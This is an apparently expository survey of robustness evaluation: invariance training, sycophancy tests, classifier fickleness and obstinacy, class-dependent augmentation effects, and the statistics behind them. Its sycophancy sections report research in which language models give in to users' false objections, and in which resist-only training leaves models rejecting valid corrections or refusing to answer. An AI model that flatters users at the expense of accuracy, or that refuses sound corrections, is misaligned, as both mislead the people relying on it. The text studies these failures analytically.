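When a model applies the same rule throughout, the result can be real invariance or lost sensitivity, depending on whether the rule leaves out something that matters. GPT-5.6 Sol changes its choice when the sure amount changes, so its answers do depend on the question. But its certainty equivalent was 9.50 whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a human. Three more of the nine models tested also made no meaningful distinction between recipients. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious for a human, with a certainty equivalent of 7.98, than for itself, at 9.10.

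No exact method determines how cautious a model should be on someone else's behalf, so it is not certain that changing who benefits should change the answer. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that people tend to avoid risk, so a model that considered their preferences should become more cautious. If they are right, the model that was less stable under rewording was also the one that responded to a relevant change, and ranking by stability alone would put it last.

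The rule also varies between settings. With gambles in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at an expected value of $10, but at $10 million it gave up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. Showing that it calculates in one test therefore does not establish how it decides in others.

### Steadier because of less randomness?

Many models sample their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the prompt is identical. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, whatever the wording. Two runs on the same question will disagree 18% of the time, and a tester who changed the template between them might attribute the disagreement to the template. Lowering the temperature would remove the disagreement without changing how the model processes the question.

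Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, tested *faithfulness detectors*, programs that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A detector should give the same verdict when someone paraphrases or translates the reasoning. The verdicts did change, but more than 80% of the instability came from the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a run. Before the study, Mohammad and colleagues had predicted that harmless changes would account for a violation rate above 0.25, but the figure was 0.050 for an existing detector and 0.074 for SIFT, the detector they had trained for invariance.

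Compared with a single run of the best existing detector, SIFT reduced total violations by 64% and raised the overall robustness score from 0.67 to 0.72. But combining four runs of an ordinary detector raised its score to 0.71 with no invariance training, so averaging out noise could provide most of the benefit of the training. SIFT also withheld a verdict on 51% of the reasoning samples.

Testers can separate noise from sensitivity by repeating each prompt unchanged and comparing the variation between repeats with the variation between wordings. When Mikaelson and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 5, the certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens between repeated runs. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46 tokens, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the change. Sadrieh and Hua and colleagues avoided this noise by always taking the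 model's most likely next word.

### Confidence that never changes

Many systems report how likely their answers are to be correct. Researchers usually judge these estimates by *calibration*, which means that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) adds tests for two other properties. A confidence estimate should stay stable when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and it should change when the answer is different.

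A constant estimate shows why both are needed. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions, and a program attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer. The program is perfectly calibrated on average. If $c(q,a)$ is its confidence in answer $a$ to question $q$, then for a reworded question $q'$ and a different answer $b$,

$$|c(q,a)-c(q',a)| = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad |c(q,a)-c(q,b)| = 0.$$

The program's zero for stability is the best possible score, but its zero for sensitivity is the worst, because it assigns the same confidence to Sydney being the capital of Australia as to Canberra.

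A program that reported random numbers would do the reverse, failing on stability but appearing sensitive. Measuring the size of the change is therefore not enough, and the tester should also check that confidence is higher for the correct answer. Even then, a program might distinguish two answers without using the question, for example by favouring the more familiar name. A tester could check for this by changing the question so that the other answer becomes correct.

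### Fickle and obstinate classifiers

Chen, Ji and Evans described the danger of one-sided training in *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022), before most of this work on prompts. They call a text classifier *fickle* if it changes its prediction after an edit that preserves the correct answer, and *obstinate* if it keeps its prediction after an edit that changes the correct answer. They found that training methods that made classifiers less fickle also made them more obstinate. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same pattern in image classifiers, and Dong and Qin later found it in graph networks.

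Chen, Ji and Evans proposed training on both kinds of pair, whereas a penalty such as PPCL's uses only answer-preserving ones.

Among the methods that Sadrieh compared, CoIN comes closest to this remedy. It trains a model to represent two wordings of the same example similarly and examples with different answers differently. But its contrasting examples are separate questions, so the model can distinguish them without detecting small edits that change the answer. CoIN separated the examples as intended when the text included the correct answer. When the model had only the prompt, as it does in use, most of that separation disappeared, and CoIN did not reliably reduce the variance between wordings.

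## Chatbots trained not to give in to pushback

A chatbot should sometimes change its answer when a user objects, but never when the user only rewords the question. Suppose a chatbot names the capital of Australia and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The chatbot should keep its answer if it said Canberra and change it if it said Sydney.

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often measure it by counting answer flips. The model answers a question, the user objects, and the tester records whether the answer changes. In 2023, Laban and colleagues found that ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure in its study of such tests.

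A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on a flip test. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) found that OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, never changed its answer when it had to give its final answer immediately after the objection. When it could write a full reply first, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones, changes that the immediate-answer test missed.

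### Counting both directions

A two-way test includes objections to right answers, where the model should keep its answer, and valid corrections of wrong answers, where it should change it. The correct answer to the question stays the same in both cases, but valid corrections serve the same purpose as answer-changing edits in other tests because they require the model to change its response.

In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions and the user disputes every answer, wrongly when the model is right and correctly when it is wrong. The team then trains the model to resist pushback. (The example ignores changes from one wrong answer to another.)

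| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at the start | 60 | 60 |
| Right answers abandoned | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 28 | 14 |
| Total flips | 40 | 20 |
| Right answers at the end | 76 | 68 |

The flip rate and the rate at which the model abandons right answers both fall by half, but the model ends the conversations with eight fewer right answers than before.

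Ook Lee gives a formula for when this happens. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right at the start, $k$ the share of right answers that the model abandons and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects, pushback changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak,$$

which is positive when $a < c/(c+k)$. In the example, $c/(c+k)$ is about 78% both before and after training, because both rates halved. The training therefore halves the effect of pushback, whether that effect is good or bad. At a starting accuracy of 60% it halves a benefit. At 90%, the same rates would leave the untrained model with 79 right answers and the trained one with about 84.5, so the training would help.

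### SycEval and its two kinds of flip

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes of answer by direction. It calls a change from wrong to right *progressive* sycophancy and one from right to wrong *regressive*. The study tested three commercial chatbots on mathematics problems and medical questions.

| Model | Progressive | Regressive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.22% | 9.25% | 62.47% |
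| Claude Sonnet | 39.13% | 18.31% | 57.44% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 42.32% | 14.40% | 56.71% |

Gemini had the highest total sycophancy rate of the three models but the fewest flips to wrong answers. Across all three models, the total was 58.19%, and about three quarters of that came from wrong answers becoming right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same test but counts only flips to wrong answers, because a flip to a right answer is not clearly an error.

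Even the separate columns need careful reading, because both rates are shares of all cases. A model that starts with more wrong answers therefore has more opportunities for progressive flips and fewer for regressive ones. Dividing progressive flips by the number of initially wrong answers, and regressive flips by the number of initially correct ones, would remove this effect.

The objections came in four strengths, each adding to the one before: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. Plain contradictions produced the most progressive flips and fabricated citations the most regressive. Fanous and colleagues also found more flips when the objection came before the model's answer than after it.

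Gupta and colleagues show that, at the two weaker strengths, this last comparison changes both when the user objects and whether the objection names a rival answer. An objection made in advance names one, while one made afterwards only says that the model is wrong. They wrote a later objection that also names an answer and tested it on small open models. Across five combinations of model and task format, naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five combinations.

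On multiple-choice questions, naming an answer in the objection raised the share of right answers that Qwen2.5-3B abandoned from 18.5% to 43.5%, but it raised the share of wrong answers that the model corrected much more, from 12.1% to 77.8%. A tester whose objections never named an answer would have concluded that this model rarely accepts a correction.

### Training to resist, to accept, or both

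Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models in each direction separately and then in both. To create the training data, they had two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the program collected several alternative replies under different instructions. Some told the model to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and others told it to always disagree or to agree when possible. The result was a tree of possible conversations, in which each reply $y$ received the score

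$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y'),$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies that follow directly from it. A reply therefore earns credit for being right and for leading the conversation to right answers later.

The models were then trained to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same turn. The resist-only models were trained only on pairs in which the better reply held firm, while the balanced models were trained on equal numbers of these and pairs in which the better reply gave in.

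In the test, too, the other speaker argued against a right answer in half the conversations and against a wrong answer in the other half.

| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| | Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
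| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

After resist-only training, the smaller models accepted correct corrections about two thirds less often, and the largest model more than three quarters less often. All three models did worse on average than before training.

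Resist-only training looked much better on one-directional tests. It reduced the rate at which an adversary could talk the 70B model into a false claim from 60.8% to 15.1%, compared with 22.7% for balanced training. On an "Are you sure?" test, the untrained 70B model lost 33 points of accuracy after the challenge, while the resist-only model lost 0.4. But the resist-only model's accuracy before the challenge had dropped from 73.1% to 43.9%, because in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer, which left it with fewer right answers to lose. Those refusals probably also explain why the 70B model became slightly worse at keeping right answers, the only thing resist-only training was meant to improve.

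With balanced training, both Llama models got better at resisting pushback and at accepting corrections, which is good evidence that a model can learn to resist without becoming less willing to accept corrections. However, Mistral's acceptance of corrections fell by 6.4 points, about as much as the results varied between training runs. On the "Are you sure?" test, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy before being challenged fell from 61.6% to 54.7%.

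Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined what determines when the balanced 8B model changes its answer. They could predict its choice about 96% of the time from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the rival answer. Knowing whether the rival answer was correct did not significantly improve the prediction. Relying on these probabilities works well on trivia, where a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce, but it could make a model reject sound evidence for an answer to which it assigns a low probability.

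### What recent studies find about the cost

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested for this side effect on four kinds of question. Their pressure message suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. Their evidence message supplies a reference note, such as a Wikipedia passage, that supports the right answer. They trained four open models with preference pairs that reward keeping a right answer under pressure.

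The largest loss came on a fact-checking dataset, where Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers 32.9 points less often after training but also corrected wrong answers 53.7 points less often when it saw the reference note. After the same training, on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the model abandoned right answers 41.9 points less often and corrected wrong answers 9.6 points more often when it saw the note.

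The training reduced yielding in three of the models on all four datasets, giving twelve successful cases. Acceptance of evidence fell in nine of them. Ma and colleagues presented each note both as a reference and as the user's own claim and counted a fall in either, so the nine include some small losses. In one case, acceptance rose by 5.0 points when the note was presented as a reference and fell by 1.2 when it was presented as the user's claim. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, seldom yielded before the training, which made it yield more.

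Adding examples that reward accepting evidence helped. On the fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B still gave in to pushback 26.4 points less than before any training, and its use of evidence now rose slightly. But across all models and datasets, training on both kinds of example failed to improve both abilities in 7 of 16 cases, so the balanced result of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues does not always hold.

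The training method also affects how much a model loses its willingness to accept valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a user tentatively suggests the right answer after a model has answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 64.8% to 79.6% and still resisted misleading users.

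*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found a similar pattern among recent commercial models. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 rejected many correct ones. Comparing two finished products can't show that anti-sycophancy training caused the difference. But instructions not to be sycophantic also made the models less likely to accept suggestions from trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

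Instead of training a model to be less sycophantic, researchers can try *steering* it, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its hidden states while it runs. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered a Llama model away from agreement. Its agreement fell by 89% on questions where it had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, and by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. In Ook Lee's experiments, the side effect was as large as the intended effect. Steering Qwen3-4B lowered the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also lowered the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, and left accuracy unchanged.

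### Room to think again

Ook Lee ran that steering test with no written reply before the final answer, and other results in the same paper suggest that this matters. The user always expressed the same doubt, without giving evidence or a different answer. With replies of at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The short replies would score better on a test that counted only abandoned right answers.

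The two behaviours also looked less connected inside the model when it could reason at length. Ook Lee trained a probe on hidden states to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The probe improved on a prediction from the model's initial confidence alone when replies were short, but not when the model could reply in full. Part of the apparent conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction may therefore come from cutting replies short. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and answered only multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how far this extends to larger chatbots.

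### A bare objection and a sound argument

For most edits in robustness tests, a tester can work out the right response from the edited input and the correct answer. With pushback, the right response also depends on what evidence the user has offered. *BASIL* (2025) points out that changing an answer can be rational when the objection contains valid evidence. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval for giving the same label to a model that gives in to pressure and a model that accepts a valid correction.

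Ma and colleagues keep separate counts for bare objections and for arguments, which is a start. But the reference notes in their test always support the right answer, so a model could do well by following every note without judging it. A matched control would be a note of the same form that supports a wrong answer. SycEval's fabricated citations come close to this, and they led models away from right answers more often than its other objections did.

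However, it is not obvious that a model should resist every misleading note. Shapira and colleagues attributed the same false claims to different sources and found that models accepted the claims more often when the source had a better stated record of accuracy. They argue that testers should judge a changed answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. By that standard, a model can reasonably accept a false claim from a reliable source, but it is unreasonable for it to switch even to the right answer just because a user insisted.

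Scoring by correctness reverses both verdicts. It also credits Qwen3-4B for correcting wrong answers when the user asked only "Are you sure?", which the model did by working through the question again. Under the standard of Shapira and colleagues, whether those changes were justified depends on the reasoning in the reply, which a count of flips leaves out.

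## Which test catches which kind of lost sensitivity

Running all the measures on the same models makes it easier to compare what each one misses. The numbers in this comparison are invented. A team has a model that solves school arithmetic problems but sometimes changes its answer when someone adds an irrelevant sentence, such as "Tom's brother owns a red bicycle." The team retrains it in five ways to ignore such additions.

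### Six models on the same tests

One of the five retrained models learns exactly what the team wanted. The second is dulled and responds 60% less to every edit, harmless or not. The third ignores negations. The fourth ignores anything added to a problem, including relevant facts such as "Tom then gives away two apples". The fifth ignores short irrelevant sentences, which the team tests, but long ones still confuse it.

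The team has five equally large families of answer-changing edits: negations, number swaps, unit changes, reversed comparisons ("more" to "fewer") and reversed roles ("Tom pays Ann" to "Ann pays Tom"). A model's response to an edit is how many points the edit lowers the probability of the model's old answer, so higher is better. For simplicity, each model responds equally to every pair in a family, and its response to each of the last three families is the same as its response to number swaps.

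| Measure | Starting model | Sound | Dulled | Ignores negations | Ignores additions | Confused by long additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Invariance score, short additions | 85% | 97% | 94% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Number swaps (unmatched control) | 80 | 80 | 32 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Answer-changing additions (matched control) | 80 | 80 | 32 | 80 | 5 | 80 |
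| Negations | 80 | 80 | 32 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Average of the five families | 80 | 80 | 32 | 65 | 80 | 80 |
| Imbalance of the five families | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower-tail response | 80 | 80 | 32 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Relative sensitivity | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Invariance score, long additions | 60% | 95% | 84% | 95% | 99% | 60% |

All four faulty models pass on both clean accuracy and the invariance score. Clean accuracy misses the faults because the clean problems contain no additions and few negations that decide the answer. The model that ignores every addition gets the highest invariance score. Severe damage can also lower clean accuracy, as it did on Dong and Qin's larger graphs, but a tester can't count on that.

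The unmatched control exposes only the dulled model, because the other faults don't affect number swaps. The matched control, an answer-changing edit of the same form as the trained ones, also exposes the model that ignores additions, but the model that ignores negations passes it. A breakdown by family exposes the model that ignores negations but misses the one that ignores additions, because none of the five families adds anything. If the team includes the matched control as a sixth family, the breakdown exposes all three models.

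Imbalance, the Gini coefficient of the responses, detects only the lost negations, because the dulled model's responses are all equally weak. The lower-tail response detects both faults. Balogh shows that it equals the smallest mean response of any group containing a fifth of the pairs, so a high value rules out a collapse in any family that large, even one the tester did not think to separate. It can still miss a collapse in a smaller family. If negations made up one pair in twenty, the lower-tail response of the model that ignores them would be about 61.

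Both measures need graded responses. If the tester records only whether the answer changed, neither measure adds information beyond the average. When the answer changes on a share $p$ of the pairs, the imbalance is exactly $1-p$, and the lower-tail response is zero if at least a fifth of the pairs get no response.

Relative sensitivity here is a model's response to a harmless addition divided by its response to changing the same number of words at random. This test detects the dulled model, whose ratio is no better than at the start, but not the other three. The model that ignores every addition gets the best ratio because its response to harmless additions is almost zero.

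The model that long additions confuse matches the sound model in every row except the last, the only one that uses long additions.

### An average that rises while one class collapses

A breakdown can use classes of input as well as families of edits. It is needed in either case because one category has little weight in an average. If nine families improve by 5 points each and a tenth falls by 40, the average still rises by half a point.

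Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, found that random cropping in ordinary image training can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops, which show the network only part of each photograph. Average accuracy rose as they lowered the smallest permitted crop from the whole picture to 8% of it. But random cropping lowered accuracy from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". With 1,000 equally large classes, a 22-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.022 points.

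The damage can carry over to another task. Balestriero and colleagues reused the networks trained on ImageNet to classify plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, training only a new final layer. Accuracy on one of the 10,000 iNaturalist classes fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training included random crops.

They also tested, for each ImageNet class, the hypothesis that cropping had improved performance on that class. They rejected it for 4.5% of classes at the 95% confidence level and 2.6% at the 99% level. If cropping had made no difference to any class, chance would produce about 5% and 1%, so the 2.6% is better evidence that cropping harmed some classes. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't change the images, they rejected improvement for 30.3% of classes at the 95% level. A training method can therefore affect classes unevenly without damaging the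 images.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explain how cropping can cause lost sensitivity. The label is still correct for many cropped photographs, but a small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel. The crop keeps the label "car", so the network learns to call pictures of wheels cars.

This explains why it didn't help to switch off random crops for the classes that lost accuracy, as Balestriero and colleagues had tried. In this example, that would leave the wheel images uncropped but still crop the car images. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the 50 classes that the network had begun to assign wrongly to more images, such as "car".

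| Training | All 1,000 classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops of at least 60% | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| Crops of at least 8% (standard) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| No random crops for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Milder crops for 50 overpredicted classes | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The standard crops raise average accuracy by 2.1 points, but the worst-hit classes lose 5.2. Using milder crops for the overpredicted classes recovers nearly half of that loss with almost no drop in average accuracy. A breakdown by class should therefore report which wrong answers a model gives, since the class that loses accuracy may not be the one whose training caused the loss.

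Some of the reported harm comes from the labels. Many ImageNet photographs fit several classes, and "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any label that human annotators had judged plausible, the drop in the worst-hit classes shrank from about 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. Even "barn spider", the most striking example, scored best with the strongest cropping. But about 10% of the confusions they examined were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows, which ambiguous labels don't explain.

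*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) summarises the unevenness as the range of class accuracies and compares it with and without augmentation. This is convenient for 1,000 classes, but the range, like the imbalance index, stays the same if every class loses 10 points.

### Which edits matter depends on the task

An evaluator can't reuse the list of families from a study of a different task. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applied up to 17 kinds of small linguistic change to six tasks, with about 100 edited examples for each combination. GPT-4o wrote the edits, and people checked them and updated the correct answer where an edit had changed it.

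Their score is the percentage of pairs on which a model gets one version right and the other wrong, so lower is better. For finding names, which allows partial credit, it is the average change in the task score. The table shows averages over eight models for the first four tasks and five for the last two.

| Edit | Finding names | Resolving pronouns | Spotting contradictions | Judging sentiment | Mathematics | Following instructions |
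|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Names and customs of other regions | 25.8 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Capital letters | 11.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |

Changing sentences from active to passive hardly affects a model's performance on mathematics, but it is the most disruptive edit when the model has to work out whom "he" refers to. A team that chose its tests from the mathematics results would therefore leave out the edit that matters most for pronouns. Capital letters matter for finding names because they mark many names in English.

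The score counts a change from wrong to right as a fault because the model still depends on the wording. Most of the changes behind the 25.8 in the table were improvements, because the new names were usually easier to find.

The negation scores also combine two kinds of error, keeping an outdated answer and changing a correct one. Negation changed the correct answer in 49% of the pronoun examples and 53% of the sentiment examples. Both tasks have two possible answers, so a model that ignored every negation would score about 49 and 53. The actual averages are 24.4 and 19.1, so the models do respond to many negations. Separating the pairs by whether the correct answer changed would show how many errors of each kind they make.

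Otmakhova and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on mathematics. The average score across 13 kinds of edit fell from 10.8 for the smaller model to 5.5 for the larger one. The score for negation fell only from 22 to 18, a difference that chance could explain. They conclude that larger models become more robust only to superficial changes. Yet the score for replacing words with synonyms and similar terms fell from 12 to 5, and the score for casual style fell from 16 to 6.

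In the mathematics task, negation was the only edit that could change the correct answer. A better explanation for these numbers is that the larger model had become steadier under harmless edits without clearly getting better at responding to edits that could change the answer. This may not hold for other models, since GPT-5 scored 7 on the same negations.

### Dividing by the starting score

Models with different starting accuracies are hard to compare. Suppose harmless edits lower one model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81 and another's from 0.30 to 0.27. The *relative drop*, which is the loss divided by the starting accuracy, is 10% for both.

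*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) argues against using the relative drop in score. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%, so improvements can dominate an average. The relative drop is also undefined for any improvement from a score of zero. Zero scores are common when a tester scores one question at a time, because each original answer is either right or wrong. Leaving these cases out can bias the average.

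They propose *Cohen's h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{after}}} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where an observed proportion varies less from sample to sample than it does near one half, so a change of a given size is easier to distinguish from chance. On the stretched scale, random variation is roughly the same everywhere. The first model's fall has a size of $2.498 - 2.240 \approx 0.26$ and the second's $1.159 - 1.093 \approx 0.07$. $h$ is defined for every pair of scores from 0 to 1, and reversing a change only reverses its sign. Ackerman and colleagues divide $h$ by $\pi$ so that it ranges from −1 to 1.

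Cohen's h also has the same size whether the tester counts successes or errors, while the relative change depends on which is counted. Both models lose 10% of their successes, but the first model's errors rise from 10% to 19%, an increase of 90%, and the second's rise from 70% to 73%, an increase of about 4%.

Ackerman and colleagues report both the average $h$ and the average of its absolute value. When they reworded the PopQA questions, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.33. The average $h/\pi$ was −0.04, but the average absolute value was 0.15, because rewording helped on some questions and hurt on others. Flan-T5-XXL had one of the two lowest average absolute values, 0.06, and also the lowest accuracy, 0.13.

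Cohen's h is a better way to compare changes in accuracy, but it can't detect lost sensitivity when all the edits are harmless. In the invented example, the sound model and the one that ignores negations have the same clean accuracy and invariance score. If they also have the same accuracy after harmless edits, any formula that uses only these numbers gives both models the same result.

### How many pairs a family needs

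Breakdowns require more data, because each family needs enough pairs of its own. If a model responds to a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 50 pairs and a rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is $1.96 \times 0.071$, or about 14 percentage points either way. Balogh's general families have 50 pairs each, and ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 photographs per class. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

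| Pairs in a family | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

A margin of 5 points in each of sixteen families would take about 6,400 pairs. The true margin is wider if many pairs come from the same sentence template, because those pairs are not independent.

The formula fails near 0% and 100%, where it can give a margin of zero. Dong and Qin use the *Wilson interval*, which contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. When there are no failures, this interval extends to 3.7% for 100 pairs and 7.1% for 50. Otmakhova and colleagues give an interval from 0 to 0 in such cases, which makes the absence of failures look more certain than it is.

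Testing both models on the same pairs makes a real loss easier to detect in a small sample. Suppose the starting model responds to 35 of 50 pairs and the retrained one to 27, a loss of 16 points. If the two models had seen different pairs, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points, so the loss could be due to chance. Now suppose they saw the same pairs, and 10 drew a response only from the starting model and 2 only from the retrained one. By McNemar's test, which Dong and Qin used for the same purpose, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time.

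That is weak evidence if the tester has looked at twenty families, because about one of them would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. The tester can correct for the number of comparisons, as Dong and Qin do, or collect new pairs for the suspicious family and test it again.

### How to check a reported robustness gain

An evaluator who sees a higher robustness score can check it in this order.

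1. Get the counts for the old and new models on the same inputs, including clean accuracy. Calculate what a constant answer would score, and run the model with the relevant input removed.
2. Find out which edits the new model learned to ignore. Have people or an exact program check a sample from every class, because the same edit can preserve the answer in one class and change it in another.
3. Decide how large a loss of sensitivity would matter in use, and collect enough pairs in each family to detect it.
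4. Make answer-changing edits of the same form as the training edits, and run both models on them. Check that the new answers are correct as well as different.
5. Add other families of answer-changing edits that matter for this task. Report each family separately, along with the wrong answers that have become more common.
6. If responses are graded, compare the average and the lower tail before and after training. Report the numerator and denominator of any ratio, and don't accept a low imbalance without the size of the responses.
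7. Look for unwanted responses outside the original test by using other harmless edits, stronger ones and larger inputs. If the training could have made a search for failures less effective, try a different search.
8. Retest any family that seems to have lost sensitivity, using new pairs.
9. Estimate how often edits change the correct answer in actual use. If errors on harmless edits fall by $g$ points and errors on answer-changing edits rise by $m$, the new model makes fewer errors only when the share of answer-changing edits is below $g/(g+m)$. If some errors cost more than others, weight them before making the comparison.
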